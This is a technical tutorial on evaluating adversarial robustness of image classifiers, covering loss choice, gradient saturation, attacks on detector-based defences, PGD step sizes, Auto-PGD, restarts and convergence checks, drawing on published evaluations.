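The defence's other version uses an ordinary classifier to choose the label, and only the detector for that label can reject the image. The developers' loss first fooled the classifier, then raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors, even if that detector could not reject the image. Raising the score of the detector for the chosen label instead cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. For both versions, the new attack also tried every wrong class in turn, so the consistent loss may not account for the whole drop.

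An attack with an inconsistent loss can still succeed. Tramèr and colleagues also tested EMPIR, a defence that takes a majority vote of three networks. They attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, knowing that this didn't match the vote. With two classes, for example, probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 1.00 for the correct class produce a wrong vote, but their average of 0.63 favours the correct class. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031 for pixels scaled from 0 to 1. An inconsistent loss is only a problem when the attack fails, because any adversarial examples it finds are as valid as others.

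### How cross-entropy loses its gradient

The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\nabla_x z_i.$$

With two classes, $y$ and a wrong class $r$, this simplifies to

$$\nabla_x\mathrm{CE}=p_r\,(\nabla_x z_r-\nabla_x z_y),\qquad p_r=\frac{1}{1+e^{g}},$$

where $g=z_y-z_r$ is the lead of the correct class. The bracket contains the direction that the attack needs, and the factor $p_r$ shrinks it as the network becomes more confident. A gap of 5 gives a factor of about 0.0067. A gap of 110 gives about $1.7\times10^{-48}$, but the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$. The computer therefore records $p_r$ as zero, and the gradient vanishes.

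PGD under the ℓ∞ norm uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it still takes full steps when the logit gap is 5. When the gap is 110, the computed gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move, however many steps it runs.

Rounding also distorts the gradient well before the gradient disappears. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's probability $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the logit gap passes about 17. The factor $p_y-1$ is then zero, while the wrong class's probability $p_r$ is still positive. The remaining gradient raises the wrong class's logit but no longer includes the term that lowers the correct class's logit. It can therefore point in a poor direction, and a check for zero gradients won't detect the problem.

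Attack code that doesn't take the sign of the gradient has problems much sooner. Tramèr and colleagues found this fault in the evaluation of "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", a detector-based defence. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the developers' PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% of the time with the margin loss. The two losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other, so the gap led Tramèr's team to check the code. Without the sign, step size depends on gradient size. The norm of the cross-entropy gradient can be $10^{-5}$ or less on a confident prediction and as high as 1 on an uncertain one, whereas the gradient of the margin loss tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten.

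Dividing all the logits by a constant is a simple way to check for saturation, because it changes the probabilities without changing the ranking of the classes or the predicted label. Croce and Hein tried this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, using 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had little effect. Dividing the logits by constants of up to 1,000 restored the gradient and gave a much lower robust accuracy.

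### Losses computed from the logits

The margin avoids the softmax altogether. Its gradient is $\nabla_x z_r-\nabla_x z_y$, where $r$ is now the highest-scoring wrong class, and no probability multiplies it. The margin does grow with the logits, though, and Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. They proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to remove this dependence:

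$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=\frac{M(x,y)}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $M$ is the margin and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Replacing every logit $z_i$ with $az_i+b$, for any positive $a$, multiplies the top and bottom by $a$ and cancels $b$. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 8 and 4, the DLR loss is −2/6, or −0.33. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −200/600, which is the same. The margin would go from −2 to −200, and the cross-entropy gradient would vanish.

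The DLR loss is positive only when the input is misclassified, so the input that maximizes it is adversarial if any adversarial example exists. But while the input is classified correctly, the loss can rise without the wrong class's logit getting closer to the correct one. In the example, lowering the third logit from 4 to 0 raises the loss from −0.33 to −0.20 but leaves the margin at −2. An attack may waste some of its perturbation budget on such changes.

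Defensive distillation shows how much the choice of loss can matter. The method trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant, then removes the division when the network is in use, which leaves very large logits and a saturated softmax. Pintor and colleagues re-tested a distilled network on 100 MNIST images using Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Robust accuracy was 0.99 when the attack used cross-entropy and 0.00 when it used DLR. The original evaluation had reported 0.95, so Auto-PGD with cross-entropy did no better than the more basic optimiser used there. Applying ordinary PGD to the logits reduced robust accuracy to 0.01, which confirms that the softmax was the obstacle.

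The paper gives the perturbation budget as both 0.5 and 0.3, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then label 99% of them correctly.

Saturation also caused the zero gradients that *Busting the Paper Ballot* found in undefended networks. For one image of a ballot bubble, the two logits were 49.218 and −48.582, a gap of 97.8. The wrong class's probability should have been about $3.4\times10^{-43}$. 32-bit arithmetic can hold a number that small only at reduced precision, and the researchers' calculation returned zero. A similar-looking image with a gap of 36.6 kept a nonzero gradient.

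The researchers then attacked 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles with Auto-PGD at budgets of up to 255/255, at which any image is allowed. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so they used only its numerator, the logit margin. The table gives the robust accuracy of two copies of ResNet-20, one trained on clearly marked or blank bubbles and the other on a set that also included ambiguous marks.

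| Training images | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Clear bubbles | Margin | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.500 | 0 |
| With ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 0.168 | 0.647 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| With ambiguous marks | Margin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the network trained with clear bubbles, cross-entropy failed on every image even with no effective limit on the changes. But at 16/255 the two losses differed by only half a percentage point, so an evaluator who compared them only there would have seen little sign of a fault. On the other network, the fault was visible at every budget, and cross-entropy did worse with a larger budget than with a smaller one. A linear classifier in the same study had no zero gradients in this test, and both losses gave it the same robust accuracy at every budget.

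Changing the loss may not be enough if the logits themselves are a poor description of how the defence decides. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that turns each image into a feature vector $g(x)$ and picks the class whose fixed centre $\mu_i$ is nearest. Its developers used the negative distances as logits. The highest tended to be near 0 and the rest near −200, which looks like the saturation in distillation, but dividing by a constant only lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. The attack that worked minimised

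$$\lVert g(x')-\mu_t\rVert_2^2$$

for each wrong class $t$, so it moved the features directly towards a wrong centre. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

### When DLR is the weaker loss

Deep Neural Rejection adds a rejection class to a network. It scores features from several of the network's layers with support vector machines, which here compare each input with stored training examples. Robust accuracy was 0.75 in the original evaluation, which used PGD without taking the sign of the gradient. Pintor and colleagues used Auto-PGD and measured 0.02 with cross-entropy and 0.20 with DLR. Cross-entropy was the stronger loss here, the reverse of the result for distillation.

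They traced the difference to the scores. An image far from the training data resembles none of the stored examples, so all its class scores are low and nearly equal. This makes the denominator of DLR extremely small, and the loss saturates. Cross-entropy has no such denominator. If the ten ordinary classes and the rejection class have equal scores, each gets a probability of about 0.09. The gradient of the correct class's score is then multiplied by about −0.91, so the loss is far from saturation.

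The rejection class causes another problem because an untargeted loss can count it as a wrong label. The original attack sometimes got stuck there and returned images that the system rejected. Pintor and colleagues repaired the attack so that it avoided the rejection class and ran for more steps, which gave 0.03. The difference between 0.02 and 0.03 is one image out of 100.

DLR did even worse on one of the detectors from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", where Auto-PGD left a robust accuracy of 0.68 with DLR and 0.03 with cross-entropy. Pintor and colleagues report that the DLR attack could not avoid rejection by the detector, which measures how much the classifier's decision changes close to the image. Cross-entropy keeps pushing an image further into the wrong class after the label changes, which may have made the decision more stable.

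The logit-based losses do better on average in larger comparisons. Croce and Hein attacked 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, and compared Auto-PGD with the best of several ordinary PGD settings.

| Loss | Mean robust accuracy, best ordinary PGD | Mean robust accuracy, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with either the margin loss or DLR lowered average robust accuracy by 4 to 5.5 points, while switching to Auto-PGD lowered it by one or two. On individual models, robust accuracy was up to 21 points higher with the margin loss than with DLR, and never more than 5 points lower. For models trained to resist ℓ2 changes, the choice of loss made little difference.

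An evaluator can't use these averages to predict which loss will work on a new defence. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also found the margin loss the most reliable on average, but cross-entropy beat it on some models. Running both takes twice as much compute, and the evaluator should count an image as broken if either loss breaks it. If each loss breaks 60 out of 100 images and 45 of those are broken by both, together they break 75, and robust accuracy is at most 25% instead of 40%.

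### Targeting each class and changing the loss

The margin loss compares the correct class with whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, which may not be the easiest one to reach. Suppose class A's logit starts 1 below the correct class's and can never get closer than 0.2, while class B's starts 3 below but could end up 1 above. An untargeted attack tries to close the gap for A as long as A's logit is higher than B's, so it may never find the adversarial example that would be classified as B.

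A targeted loss avoids this by fixing the wrong class $t$ in advance and raising $z_t-z_y$. A multi-targeted attack repeats the run for every wrong class and keeps the best result. With a perfect optimiser it would gain nothing, since

$$\max_{x'\in B(x)}\ \max_{t\neq y}\,(z_t-z_y)=\max_{t\neq y}\ \max_{x'\in B(x)}\,(z_t-z_y).$$

Targeted runs help because each one gives PGD an easier problem. For example, if the logits were linear functions of the image, every targeted run would reach the best point for its target class, but the untargeted run could still get stuck moving toward the wrong class.

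In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) named this approach MultiTargeted and set out conditions under which it is certain to find the best perturbation. They report that it often needed fewer steps than other versions of PGD. At the time it ranked first on public leaderboards for attacks on adversarially trained models, cutting the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 model to 44.03% at a budget of 8/255. It requires one run per incorrect class, so each image needs nine runs with ten classes and 999 with a thousand. Croce and Hein limit the number of runs in their standard set of attacks by using nine target classes.

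They also wrote a targeted form of DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y)=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})}.$$

The denominator has to change because the target may be the third-ranked class. With the original denominator, the loss on a correctly classified image would then be $(z_t-z_y)/(z_y-z_t)$, which is always −1, so its gradient is zero. The new version needs at least four classes.

Tramèr and colleagues used several of these changes together to attack a defence that combines many networks through an error-correcting code. The defence's implementation passed each network's output through a sigmoid, a logarithm and a softmax, and the cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm, which made the calculation numerically unstable. They removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switched to a margin loss, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the published 57% to below 20%.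 Targeting each wrong class, using five random starts and counting an attack as successful if it succeeded at any step reduced accuracy to below 5%.

Even a margin with a fixed target can steer PGD poorly, because its gradient is the difference between two gradients that may differ greatly in size. Suppose that at one pixel the derivative of the correct class's logit is −0.5 and that of the target's is −0.01. Their difference, $-0.01-(-0.5)$, is 0.49, so PGD raises the pixel even though this lowers the target's logit. If this happens at most pixels, the attack mostly lowers the correct logit, and it may stall when that stops working. Ma and colleagues named this problem imbalanced gradients, and their attack works on the two terms separately before combining them.

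Changing the loss partway through a run can also give PGD a new direction. *Alternating Objectives* split single PGD runs into stages with different losses. Compared with single-loss runs, combining cross-entropy with the margin lowered robust accuracy by 1.05 percentage points on average, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39. These gains are small next to the difference between 0.99 and 0.00 for distillation, so it makes sense to check for saturation first.

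### Defences with a detector

When a defence can reject an input, the attack needs an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Standard attacks optimise only for the wrong label, which can make their images easier to detect. "The Odds are Odd", a 2019 defence, used this and claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

The defence compares an image's logits with the logits of noisy copies. Let $c$ be the class that the network predicts and $G_i(x)=z_c(x)-z_i(x)$ its lead over another class $i$. For random noise $\delta$, the detector computes

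$$D_i(x)=G_i(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[G_i(x+\delta)\big]$$

and rejects the image if $D_i$ is too large for any class. (The second term measures the lead of the same class $c$ on the noisy copies, and is negative if another class has overtaken it.)

Suppose the threshold is 3. An ordinary image might have a lead of 10 that falls to 9 with noise, so $D_i$ is 1 and the image passes. PGD with cross-entropy tends to produce extremely confident mistakes. If an image's lead falls from 40 to 25, $D_i$ is 15 and the detector rejects the image. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change produces images close to the boundary between two classes. If the lead goes from 0.5 to −6 with noise, $D_i$ is 6.5, which is also above the threshold.

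The developers had tried an adaptive attack that combined PGD with EOT, so that the wrong label would survive the noise. This raises the wrong label's lead on the noisy copies, but the attack rarely succeeded because its loss didn't stop the lead on the image itself from becoming abnormally large, a problem that averaging over the randomness could not correct.

Tramèr and colleagues instead gave the attack an ordinary image to imitate. They chose an unmodified image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

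$$\lVert z(x')-z(x_t)\rVert_2^2.$$

Logit matching minimizes the Euclidean distance between the logits of the attacked image $x'$ and those of $x_t$, a normal image of the wrong class. The distance doesn't have to reach zero to change the label. If the winning logit of $x_t$ leads all the others by $m$, any image whose logits are within $m/\sqrt{2}$ of those of $x_t$ gets the same label. For example, with a lead of 10, a distance of 7 is close enough.

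Logit matching fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught 17% of the images when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it used ten kinds. Matching had corrected the lead on the image itself, but nothing in the loss controlled the lead on the noisy copies. Tramèr and colleagues therefore applied EOT to the new loss, averaging the distance over the noise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\lVert z(x'+\delta)-z(x_t)\rVert_2^2\big].$$

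The attack still fooled the classifier every time, and detection fell to 0%, which is lower than the detector's false-positive rate on ordinary images.

This result applies to a detector attached to a normally trained network. Earlier research found it hard to match another class's logits on adversarially trained networks, so Tramèr and colleagues expect logit matching would probably fail if the defence used such a network. They leave open whether a different loss would work in that case.

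An attack can match features inside the network instead of the logits. Tramèr and colleagues did this against a defence that rejects images whose class probabilities look unusual. They first tried to minimise the detector's own measure of unusualness, but this was slow and did not work. On CIFAR-10, the defence classified features from an existing image network, so they matched each image's features to those of an ordinary image from another class. Everything computed from the features then looked normal, and the attack succeeded on every image.

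Adding a loss term for every check in a detector is often a poor approach. "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" rejects an image if noise changes the prediction too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change its label. The developers' adaptive attack added together four terms, three of them without a weight of their own, so one could easily drown out the rest. Tramèr and colleagues split the problem in two. They ran 100 steps of PGD to get a confidently misclassified image $x'$, and then searched along the line between it and the original,

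$$x_\alpha=\alpha x'+(1-\alpha)x,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

for an image that passed both checks. Every point on this line is within the perturbation budget if $x'$ is. A binary search works because the two checks fail at opposite ends: an image too close to the original changes label under noise, and one too close to $x'$ takes too many steps to change. If an image failed both checks, they started again from a new $x'$. The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the images.

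## Setting step size, restarts and the point the attack returns

Even with a correct gradient and a consistent loss, PGD can miss adversarial examples because of how it searches the permitted region. A label such as "PGD-100" gives only the step count, and a hundred tiny steps may move the input less than five large ones.

### Step size and reach

Under the ℓ∞ norm, each step moves a pixel by the step size α, so N steps can move it by at most Nα. An attack that starts from the unchanged image must move a pixel by ε to reach the edge of the budget. From a random start, the distance can be almost 2ε, because the pixel may start near one edge and need to reach the other.

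Ten steps of ε/10 from the unchanged image add up to ε, so a pixel reaches the edge of its allowed range only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. With ε = 8, a pixel of value 100 should be able to reach 108, but it ends at 104.8 if two of the ten steps go the wrong way.

Some published evaluations used steps that could not add up to the full perturbation budget. The original test of an ensemble defence by Pang and colleagues, which Pintor and colleagues reproduced, used ten steps of 0.003 with a budget of 0.031. Starting from the unchanged image, the attack could move each pixel by at most 0.030, even if every gradient sign was right.

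Carlini and colleagues expect the required number of steps to be proportional to the budget and inversely proportional to the step size. They report that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at a budget of 8/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1/255. With that step size, 100 steps can cover 12.5 times the budget. The ratio Nα/ε is worth reporting next to the step count, since a value near 1 means the attack could reach the edge of the budget only if nearly every step went in the same direction.

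### Normalising the gradient

These distances assume that the code takes the sign of the gradient. Under the ℓ2 norm, which measures the overall length of the change, the equivalent is to divide the gradient by its own length:

$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_B\left(x_i+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla L(x_i,y)}{\lVert\nabla L(x_i,y)\rVert_2}\right).$$

Either way, α alone sets the distance. If the code leaves this operation out, as "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" does, each pixel moves by α times its gradient.

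The attack used 50 steps with a step size α of 0.01 and a perturbation budget of 0.031. With a gradient norm of $10^{-5}$, a pixel moves by at most $10^{-7}$ per step and needs at least 310,000 steps to reach the edge of the budget.

Pintor and colleagues tested one of the defence's detectors with the original settings and measured a robust accuracy of 0.77. When they restored the normalisation and ran 100 steps instead of 50, it fell to 0.01. They did not test the two changes separately, but the normalisation probably accounts for most of the drop, because doubling the step count alone would only have doubled a negligible distance.

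### Steps that are too large or too small

Suppose the budget is 8, the loss peaks when one pixel has risen by 3, and the classifier mislabels the image only if the rise is between 2.5 and 3.5. With a step size of 2, PGD raises the pixel by 2 and then to 4. The gradient is now negative, so the next step returns the pixel to 2, and it alternates between 2 and 4 for the rest of the run. With a step size of 16, clipped to the budget, it alternates between 8 and −8. A step size of 0.01 would reach 2.5 after 250 steps, but a run of 100 steps ends at 1. A step size of 1 succeeds on the third step.

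PGD with small steps can also get stuck at a local maximum of the loss near the starting point. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at extremely small step sizes, which did not give better final results. Even at ε/100, 1,000 steps could cover ten times the budget, so the distance the attack could travel does not explain this.

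Their comparison of 43 models shows how much the choice alone can matter. The table gives robust accuracy for five CIFAR-10 defences after 100 steps and five restarts with cross-entropy. The budget is 8/255 except for Pang and colleagues' ensemble, where it is 0.02.

| Defence | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
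| Carmon and colleagues | 62.01% | 61.86% | 63.15% | 61.47% |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 69.36% |
| Mustafa and colleagues | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |
| Pang and colleagues | 7.27% | 5.96% | 17.23% | 3.53% |

The step size changes the result by less than two points for the first two defences and by 9 to 13 points for the others. The best fixed step for Zhang and Xu's model is the worst for Pang and colleagues' ensemble. A step of ε/4 with momentum was most often the best fixed setting, so it is a sensible first choice but not a sufficient test.

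A step of 2ε sends every pixel with a nonzero gradient to an edge of its range, wherever it started. Croce and Hein compare this to an informed random search. They suspect that when this step size works best, the defence has distorted the loss surface so that ordinary gradient ascent fails. Zhang and Xu's model fits this explanation, since other attacks in the same study reduced its robust accuracy to 36.45%, far lower than cross-entropy attacks did at any step size.

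Robust accuracy that stays the same at every step size is also suspicious. On a defence by Atzmon and colleagues, it was exactly 78.94% at every step size tested, and also under Auto-PGD. This is the saturated network whose logits Croce and Hein rescaled, and when the gradient is zero, changing the step size does not help the attack.

Carlini and his co-authors suggest checking the step size on a particular defence by plotting the loss on a single image over a run. If the loss does not improve on most steps, a smaller step may help.

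### How Auto-PGD sets its own step size

Auto-PGD starts with large steps to explore the permitted region and shortens them when progress slows. The evaluator chooses only the total number of steps, N, because Croce and Hein fixed all the other constants.

The initial step size is 2ε. After one ordinary PGD step, the attack adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous movement. It first computes where plain PGD would go,

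$$z_{k+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_k+\alpha_k\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_k,y))\big),$$

and then combines that move with the last one:

$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_k+0.75\,(z_{k+1}-x_k)+0.25\,(x_k-x_{k-1})\big).$$

Suppose the budget is 8, the step size is 16, and the first step moved a pixel from 100 to 108. If the gradient is now negative, plain PGD moves the pixel to 92. Auto-PGD adds three quarters of the new step (−16) and one quarter of the previous one (8), which moves the pixel to 98. Momentum therefore lets the attack try values between the limits of 92 and 108 while the step is still large.

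After every step, the attack compares the loss with the highest so far and saves the image if it is a new best. It reconsiders the step size only at checkpoints, which fall at fractions $p_j$ of the run, rounded up to whole steps:

$$p_0=0,\quad p_1=0.22,\quad p_{j+1}=p_j+\max(p_j-p_{j-1}-0.03,\ 0.06).$$

For a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The gaps shrink so that the attack explores for longer at the start and adjusts more often towards the end.

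At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

1. The loss rose on fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint. At step 22, for example, it must have risen at least 17 times for the step size to pass.
2. The attack did not halve the step size at the previous checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The second condition catches loops that the first would miss. If the loss rises on four steps and falls all the way back on the fifth, it has risen on 80% of the steps with no net increase.

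Whenever the attack halves the step, it also returns to the best image found so far, because short steps are only useful near a promising point. If it halves the step at each of the first seven checkpoints, the step falls from 2ε to ε/64. With a budget ε of 8 brightness levels, the step falls from 16 levels to an eighth of a level.

Auto-PGD's checkpoints depend on the total number of steps, N, so a run of 1,000 steps keeps its initial step size until at least step 220. Its first 100 steps differ from a complete 100-step run, so an evaluator has to run Auto-PGD separately for each step count. Croce and Hein found that longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but ended with a higher loss.

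Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the DLR loss. It mostly lost on models where a step size of 2ε worked best. Auto-PGD starts with that step size but usually reduces it during the run.

### Cycles in fixed-step PGD

When PGD uses a fixed step size and no momentum or randomness, the current image alone determines the next one. If the attack returns to an image it has already visited, it repeats the same sequence forever. It has already checked the label of every image in that loop, so further steps cannot succeed. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) uses these loops to decide when to stop the attack.

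Loops tend to form on the boundary of the permitted region. The loss may be highest outside this region, so the projection holds some pixels at the edge while others step back and forth across their best values. Doldo and colleagues saw no loops in the interior. On one CIFAR-10 model, they show one run that began alternating between two images after 845 steps and another that entered a loop of four images after 934.

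To detect a loop, their code stores a short numerical fingerprint of each image and stops when a fingerprint repeats. They tested 12 defended models with a step of ε/4 and a limit of 1,000 steps per image. The comparison run also stopped as soon as it fooled the classifier, so the savings below come from images on which the attack failed.

| Dataset | Models | Reduction in total steps | Median steps per unbroken image |
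|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 42% to 92% | 72 to 578 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46% to 96% | 33 to 442 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 2% to 96% | 34 to 1,000 |

Robust accuracy was the same with and without loop detection on every model, but the savings depend heavily on the model. On two of the CIFAR-100 networks, at least half of the unbroken images reached the 1,000-step limit without repeating a point.

A repeated point proves only that this run has finished. A different starting point, step size or loss might still cause the image to be misclassified. With Auto-PGD, a repeated point doesn't prove even that the run has finished, because momentum and a changing step size can produce different next steps from the same image. The same is true of a randomised defence, where the gradient at the same image changes from one visit to the next.

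When PGD broke an image, it usually did so quickly, with a median of two or three steps for every model. Doldo and colleagues state that some images need thousands of steps, but they did not measure this because their runs stopped at 1,000. Some of their attacks did succeed late, but raising the limit from 500 to 1,000 steps on seven CIFAR models lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.09 percentage points, or nine images out of 10,000. Much slower cases may still exist, and Carlini and colleagues cite a study in which some attacks needed a million steps.

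Doldo and colleagues also claim that fixed-step PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD, because it gave a lower robust accuracy on five of the seven CIFAR models. However, one of their Auto-PGD figures looks wrong. They report a robust accuracy of 69.35% for Carmon and colleagues' model, whereas Croce and Hein measured 61.47% with the same loss, budget and number of steps. The two groups' fixed-step PGD results for this model differ by less than 0.2 points, so the most likely explanation is that Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD incorrectly. Their claim needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

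### When to restart

A restart runs the attack again from a new random point within the budget. The evaluator counts an image as broken if any run breaks it. If each run has an independent 0.1 chance of breaking a particular image, the chance that at least one of ten runs breaks it is about 0.65. The same calculation applies to ten submissions to a randomised defence.

This calculation applies to one image at a time. Across a test set, an average success rate of 0.1 usually means that some images break easily and others never do. If the rate is 0.2 on half the images and zero on the rest, ten runs break about 45% of the images, compared with 65% if the rate were 0.1 on every image.

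More steps help while the loss is still rising. Once the loss has levelled off or PGD has entered a loop, the same computation is better spent on a new start. An evaluator can compare one run of 1,000 steps with ten runs of 100, provided that the steps in each short run are large enough to cross the permitted region. The overlap between runs shows whether more restarts are worthwhile. If two runs each break 40 images out of 100 and share 39 of them, a third will probably add little. If they share only 25, the attack's success on many images depends on the starting point.

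Carlini and colleagues recommend trying random starts at least once to see whether they change the result, and report that earlier work found using at least ten starts effective. Doldo and colleagues restarted PGD from a new random point whenever it entered a loop, with a total limit of 500 steps per image. On their seven CIFAR models, this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points compared with stopping at the first loop.

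Extra runs can also use different target classes. Croce and Hein compared five random starts of untargeted Auto-PGD with nine targeted runs, using DLR losses for both. The targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and on Zhang and Xu's model the figure fell from 49.40% to 37.54%. Some of this advantage comes from using nine runs instead of five. But on MNIST, the five random starts gave the lower robust accuracy on six of nine models.

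### Returning the best point

PGD does not improve on every step, so its last image may be worse than an earlier one. In the example with a step of 2, the pixel's change alternates between 2 and 4. If the classifier made its mistake at 4 instead of near 3, a run with an even number of steps would return an adversarial example, and a run with an odd number would not.

Pintor and colleagues found that many attack implementations return the last image even if an earlier one fooled the classifier. They re-ran the original evaluation of k-Winners-Take-All on 100 images and measured a robust accuracy of 0.67. On 23 of those images, the attack had found an adversarial example during the run but discarded it. Keeping these examples would have lowered robust accuracy to 0.44 with no extra steps. Fixing this fault, averaging the gradients and using more steps lowered it to 0.09.

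The fault was present in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. In 2025, Doldo and colleagues, who were concerned with wasted computation, reported that the standard PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans and ART still did not check for success during a run. This does not prove that the fault remains, because a library could keep the image with the highest loss without checking labels. Still, an evaluator should not assume that a current version is free of the fault.

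A simple test is to record the image and its label after every step and compare them with what the attack returns. If any recorded image is adversarial but the returned one is not, the library has the fault. Pintor and colleagues suggest fixing this without changing the library's code, by wrapping the attack in a function that tracks and returns the best image.

The wrapper should choose the image with the best loss among those the classifier mislabels. Choosing by cross-entropy alone could discard a successful image in favour of a correctly classified one. If no image succeeded, the one with the highest loss is still worth keeping for transfer attacks, because it may fool a different model. AutoAttack returned the unchanged image in such cases, which Pintor and colleagues say led to flawed transfer evaluations.

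For a randomised defence, the wrapper should compare images by their average loss over several random draws. Otherwise it may keep an image only because the classifier happened to mislabel it on one draw.

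## Comparing step counts and reading the convergence curve

After choosing the loss, the step size and the number of restarts, the evaluator still has to check whether the attack ran for enough steps. A single result such as "51.5% under PGD-100" isn't enough to tell, because an attack that stopped too early also produces an accuracy figure. The evaluator has to increase the step count, keeping the other settings fixed, and see whether the attack keeps finding more adversarial examples.

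### Running the comparison

To change only the step count, the evaluator can save the random starting points along with the test images and reuse them in each run. If a 1,000-step run uses different starting points from the 100-step run, its extra successes may come from those points rather than the extra steps.

At 1, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 steps, the code records each image's best loss so far and whether the attack has produced a wrong label at any step so far. With a fixed step size, one long run supplies nearly all of this, because its first 100 steps match those of a 100-step run from the same start. The code only needs to save the best-loss history and the step at which each image was first misclassified. Robust accuracy at $N$ steps is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly throughout the first $N$ steps. It can't rise as $N$ grows, so a rising curve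 means the recording has a bug.

Auto-PGD needs a separate run for each step count because its step sizes depend on the total number of steps. Seven runs of 10 to 1,000 steps take a total of 1,880 steps per image, compared with 1,000 for the single fixed-step run.

The one-step result also needs its own run, because the first step of a long PGD run usually covers only a fraction of the perturbation budget. The fast gradient sign method uses the whole budget in one step. The third curve below illustrates why this full-size step is the useful comparison.

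After 1,000 steps, the evaluator keeps doubling the step count. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling any chosen step count as a simple test of whether the attack improves. Only the images the model still classifies correctly need more steps. To extend a run, the code must resume from the last image it reached (with its momentum, if it uses any), because resuming from the best image would start a different run.

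The evaluator can stop doubling the step count when a doubling breaks no more images and hardly changes the best loss on those still classified correctly. The loss matters because it may climb for hundreds of steps before the label changes. Recording the logit margin helps, even if the attack maximises something else, because the margin reaches zero just as the label is about to change. If the best margin on an unbroken image went from −0.9 at 500 steps to −0.4 at 1,000, another doubling is worthwhile. If it was −6.0 both times, more steps of the same attack will probably not help.

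### Three curves

The figures in this table are invented. Each of the three models labels 850 of 1,000 test images correctly before the attack. The one-step row uses a single step of size ε, and the other rows come from a single run with a fixed step size of ε/4.

| Steps | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full size) | 66.0% | 84.0% | 58.0% |
| 10 | 53.9% | 79.5% | 71.2% |
| 20 | 52.6% | 77.8% | 70.8% |
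| 50 | 51.9% | 75.0% | 70.5% |
| 100 | 51.6% | 72.2% | 70.5% |
| 200 | 51.5% | 69.0% | 70.5% |
| 500 | 51.5% | 64.1% | 70.5% |
| 1,000 | 51.5% | 60.3% | 70.5% |

The attack on model A has converged. Most of the drop in accuracy occurs in the first 20 steps, and accuracy does not change after step 200. More steps would waste computing time, so the evaluator should now try other losses, step sizes and starting points, and then test for masked gradients. The measured accuracy of 51.5% is still only an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy. A model whose gradients are zero also gives a flat curve, but that curve is usually flat from the first step and close to the accuracy on unchanged images.

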